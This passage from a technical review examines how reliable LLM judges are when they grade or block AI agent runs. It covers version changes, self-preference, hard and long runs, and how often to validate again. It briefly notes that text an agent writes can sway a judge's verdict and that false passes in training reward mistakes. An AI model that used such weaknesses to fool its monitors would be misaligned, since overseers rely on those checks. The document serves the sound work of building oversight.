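The airline's test results apply to one combination of judge model, prompt, input format, agent, type of request and use. The 93% detection rate may not hold if any of these changes. In AgentJudgeBench, for instance, how closely judges agreed with the scoring program depended far more on which agent had written the calls than on which model judged them.

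### iOSWorld

*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside et al., 2026) tested one judge on three agents. The benchmark has 133 tasks on a simulated iPhone, whose 26 apps contain the messages, payments and travel plans of one fictional user. The judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, reads the screenshots, the agent's actions and its final answer, then grades the run against a checklist and as a whole.

Four annotators first labelled 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, one annotator per run. The judge matched 89% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.77. The error counts imply that it caught 70 of 76 faulty runs (92%) and failed 8 of 52 correct ones (15%). Five other models then judged the same runs:

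| Judge | Kappa with annotators | Runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.77 | 39.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.72 | 35.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | 30.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.67 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 20.3% |

(By the same error counts, the annotators passed about 41%. The paper also gives a figure of 35.2%, which doesn't fit those counts.)

A team that switched from the validated judge to its larger version, GPT-5.4, would have ended up with the worst judge in the comparison. GPT-5.4 wrongly passed only one run, but it rejected 27 (52%) of the runs that the annotators had passed.

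Changing the method also affected agreement, which fell to 80%, with kappa falling to 0.61, when the judge assessed each screenshot separately and a checklist item counted as satisfied if any screenshot showed it.

Finally, annotators labelled 64 runs by two other agents:

| Agent | Runs | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 128 | 89% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 32 | 81% | 0.60 |
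| Gemini 3 Flash | 32 | 75% | 0.49 |

Jang and colleagues conclude that the judge generalises beyond Opus, but agreement probably fell. It was 78% for the two new agents together, compared with 89% before, and an exact test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.05. They attribute part of the lower kappa to the small samples and to less carefully calibrated labelling. The labelling could have lowered kappa, but a small sample makes kappa noisier without pushing it down. With only 32 Gemini runs, the true agreement for that agent could be anywhere from 57% to 89%.

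The judge's errors also depended on the type of task. All three of its errors on single-app tasks were false passes, and all five on tasks that spanned several apps were false alarms. These counts are small, but they suggest that a change in the mix of tasks could make a balanced judge lenient or strict.

### Do judges favour their own model family?

A judge might be more lenient towards agents built on its own model family. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures this self-preference against reference judgments of quality, because those agents may score higher by being better.

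Judges have so far shown little sign of favoring agents from their own model family when deciding whether a task was done. In the MobileJudgeBench study of phone agents, Wang and colleagues tested whether judges were more likely to pass failed runs by their own family, after allowing for how judges from other families treated the same agents. GPT-5-mini showed no clear difference (2.1 percentage points more lenient, with an interval from −3.4 to 7.8), and Qwen was 8.8 points harsher on its own family. In iOSWorld, GPT-5.4 Mini passed 11 of the 32 runs by an agent using the same model, while the annotators passed 13. In *ToolFailBench* (2026), a Qwen judge gave tool-use scores about 6 points lower than a GLM judge did, whether or not the agent was a Qwen model.

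Ratings of quality gave a different result in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026), where four judges rated how well agents handled customer complaints. Each judge favoured its own model family compared with the other three judges, by between 0.09 standard deviations (GPT-5) and 0.27 (Llama 3.3 70B). This hardly changed the ranking of the agents. All four judges put the GPT-5 agent first, including the DeepSeek judge, which rated it above DeepSeek's own agent. The comparison is with other judges, not human labels, so it doesn't show which judge was right.

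*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate the same output as more correct when the conversation presents it as their own, so an agent may be too lenient when grading its own work. Giving the run to a judge as a document in a new conversation is probably safer.

### When the judge model changes

The clearest measurements of how a judge's verdicts change between model versions come from judges of written work, not agent runs. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini reviewed the same research papers. The share of papers accepted fell by 52 percentage points for Claude Opus and 53 for Gemini. Running the same version again changed the verdict on at most five papers.

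Newer versions of a judge model aren't always stricter or better. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested five version changes in essay scoring, and each changed how harshly the judge scored. Agreement, measured with a weighted kappa, rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by a larger amount from 4.5 to 4.6.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, explain why one correction can't repair every version change. They write the score that version $v$ of a judge gives to item $x$ as

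$$s_v(x) = g_v\big(w_v^\top z(x) + b_v\big)$$

where $z(x)$ contains the judge's assessments on several criteria, $w_v$ the weight of each criterion and $b_v$ an offset, while $g_v$ converts the result to the scoring scale.

- If only the offset changes, all scores move in the same direction and the order stays the same. The team can recalibrate the scores or move its threshold.
- If the weights change, some items swap places. No adjustment of the old scores can reproduce the new order, so the team has to score the items again.
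- If $g_v$ becomes nearly flat, most items get the same score, and the team shouldn't use the new version.

They found all three patterns when open models scored research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific rationale for each. It could still tell good from bad in a code-review test, so a team that tested it only on code would have missed the problem.

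Switching from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 moved 33% of the proposals across the acceptance threshold. Recalibration reduced this to 19%, which would still be high for a judge that blocks individual runs.

A validated judge may not stay valid even if its model name stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a strong effect with one dated version of GPT-4o in May 2026 that had disappeared in all eight repetitions in June. The paper attributes the change to an unannounced update. This is a single case, but Mohammadi's reply-only judge also flagged fewer runs after an update to the software that runs the model.

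### Longer and harder runs

Judges do much worse on hard runs than their average accuracy suggests. For *OSReward* (2026), Sun, Cheng and colleagues had three annotators label each of 1,019 runs by agents that operate websites, phones and desktop computers. They then selected 284 hard runs, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed on, and tested 27 judges.

Every judge lost 20 to 43 percentage points of accuracy on the hard runs. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, caught 70% of failures, down from 89%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 30%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 46% of failures, down from 80%. Some decline was inevitable on runs chosen for their difficulty, but its size matters to an operator who validates a judge on routine requests and then relies on it for disputed ones.

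Longer runs seem to cause similar problems. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), judges chose the better of two runs. Their accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several did worse than guessing. These judges read two runs at once, so a judge that reads one may cope with longer runs. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that on the longest quarter of runs, judges lost more accuracy at finding the first error than at assessing individual steps. Long runs often involve harder tasks, so neither result isolates the effect of length.

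A judge's percentage agreement with human labels can barely change while its agreement beyond chance falls sharply. In *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted phone agents' failures into broad categories. It matched 76.0% of human labels in one batch and 74.3% in another, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, fell from 0.447 to 0.139. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 57% in the first batch and 70% in the second.

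### Different uses need different evidence

| Use | What validation has to show |
|---|---|
| Estimating an average success rate | Both error rates, precisely enough to correct the estimate |
| Ranking agents | Similar error rates for all the agents |
| Choosing the best of several runs | Correct ordering of runs on the same task |
| Blocking a single run | Few errors of either kind at the live fault rate |
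| Rewarding an agent in training | Few false passes, including on runs by the agent as it changes |

Suppose agent A makes a forbidden write in 20% of its runs and agent B in 30%. For both agents, a judge catches 80% of the faulty runs and flags 10% of the correct ones. It therefore flags 24% of A's runs and 31% of B's, and ranks them correctly. With detection rate $D$, false-alarm rate $F$, fault rates $\pi$ and flagged shares $q$, the gap is

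$$q_B - q_A = (D - F)(\pi_B - \pi_A)$$

The errors shrink the gap but don't reverse it, and with 1,000 runs per agent the judge would almost always rank the agents correctly. But if the same judge blocks runs, it lets through 40 of A's 200 faulty runs and stops 80 of the 800 correct ones, and collecting more runs doesn't help the customers affected by those errors.

The ranking also fails if the judge's error rates differ between agents. If the judge catches only half of B's faulty runs, it flags 22% of B's runs, and B looks safer than A.

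The judge's errors mostly cancelled out in iOSWorld too. It got 14 of the 128 Opus runs wrong, but it passed 50 runs and the annotators passed 52. In OSReward, small changes to the screenshots that judges received barely affected average accuracy but reversed 5% to 7% of individual verdicts. Rerunning the same judge with some randomness reversed 6% to 9%.

Wang and colleagues compared 30 judges on 24 combinations of agent and benchmark to test which measures of judge quality predict a correct ranking. Balanced accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with how well a judge reproduced the human ranking. Precision, the share of runs passed by the judge that had succeeded, had zero correlation with it. A very strict judge can have high precision and still reject so many good runs that the ranking suffers. The 0.87 may be somewhat too high because they measured judge quality and ranking on the same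 runs.

Choosing the best of several attempts needs a different test. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four chat answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. But the useful measure here is how much of the possible gain over a random choice the judge achieves:

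$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{judge's choice} - \text{random choice}}{\text{best choice} - \text{random choice}}$$

where each term is an average reference score. Recovery was only 21.0%. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, since some prompts had better answers overall. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and two answers received the same score in about two thirds of comparisons. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%.

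These were chat answers, but the same problem could easily affect agent runs. A judge may correctly rate simple cancellations as likely to succeed, yet be unable to identify which of four attempts at a difficult one succeeded. If it outputs only pass or fail, it also can't choose among the attempts it passes.

When a judge is used in training, every false pass rewards a mistake. *CUA-Universe* (2026) uses one judge both to score agents and to filter training data. Three annotators who didn't see the judge's scores checked 480 runs it had accepted and 480 it had rejected. Of the accepted runs, 475 had fully succeeded and the other five had partly succeeded. Of the rejected runs, 25 had fully succeeded. Rejecting these loses some training data but doesn't reward mistakes.

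The evidence that a judge's precision matters more than its overall accuracy when training agents is still limited. Wang and colleagues trained phone agents with two judges that were both 88.8% accurate. The agent trained with the more precise judge reached 42.6% success on easy tasks at its best, compared with 39.9% for the other, but the two tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training. Training changes the agent, so a judge validated at the start may face different failures later. Text the agent writes can also sway a judge's verdict.

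### When to validate again

If only the judge changes, the airline can reuse its 600 labelled runs. It should rerun the judge on them after any change to the model, the prompt, the input format or the software that runs the model. Before a switch, Zhang and Yang recommend a check of about 200 calls on labelled examples from the same domain, or more if the result is close to a limit. The airline's set contains only 30 faulty runs, so it would reveal a collapse in detection but could miss a moderate decline. Matched pairs can add faulty cases with little effort.

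Other changes require people to label new runs:

- The airline replaces or retrains the agent.
- The agent takes on a new kind of request, or its conversations become much longer.
- The policy or the booking software changes, which may also make some of the old labels wrong.
- The judge gets a new use, such as blocking cancellations instead of selecting runs for review.

An unexplained change in the share of flagged runs should also prompt a check. The judge flagged 7.5% of runs in the airline's test. If that rises to 12% in live use, the airline can first rerun the judge on the labelled set. If its verdicts are the same as before, the live runs have probably changed, and people should label a fresh sample of them.

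The share of runs that the judge flags can stay steady even as the judge gets worse. If faults rose from 5% to 7% of runs while the share of faults it detects fell from 93% to about two thirds, the judge would still flag 7.5% of runs. Reliability statistics that need no labels can't detect this either. The airline therefore needs people to label a small random sample of runs at regular intervals, including runs that the judge passed.
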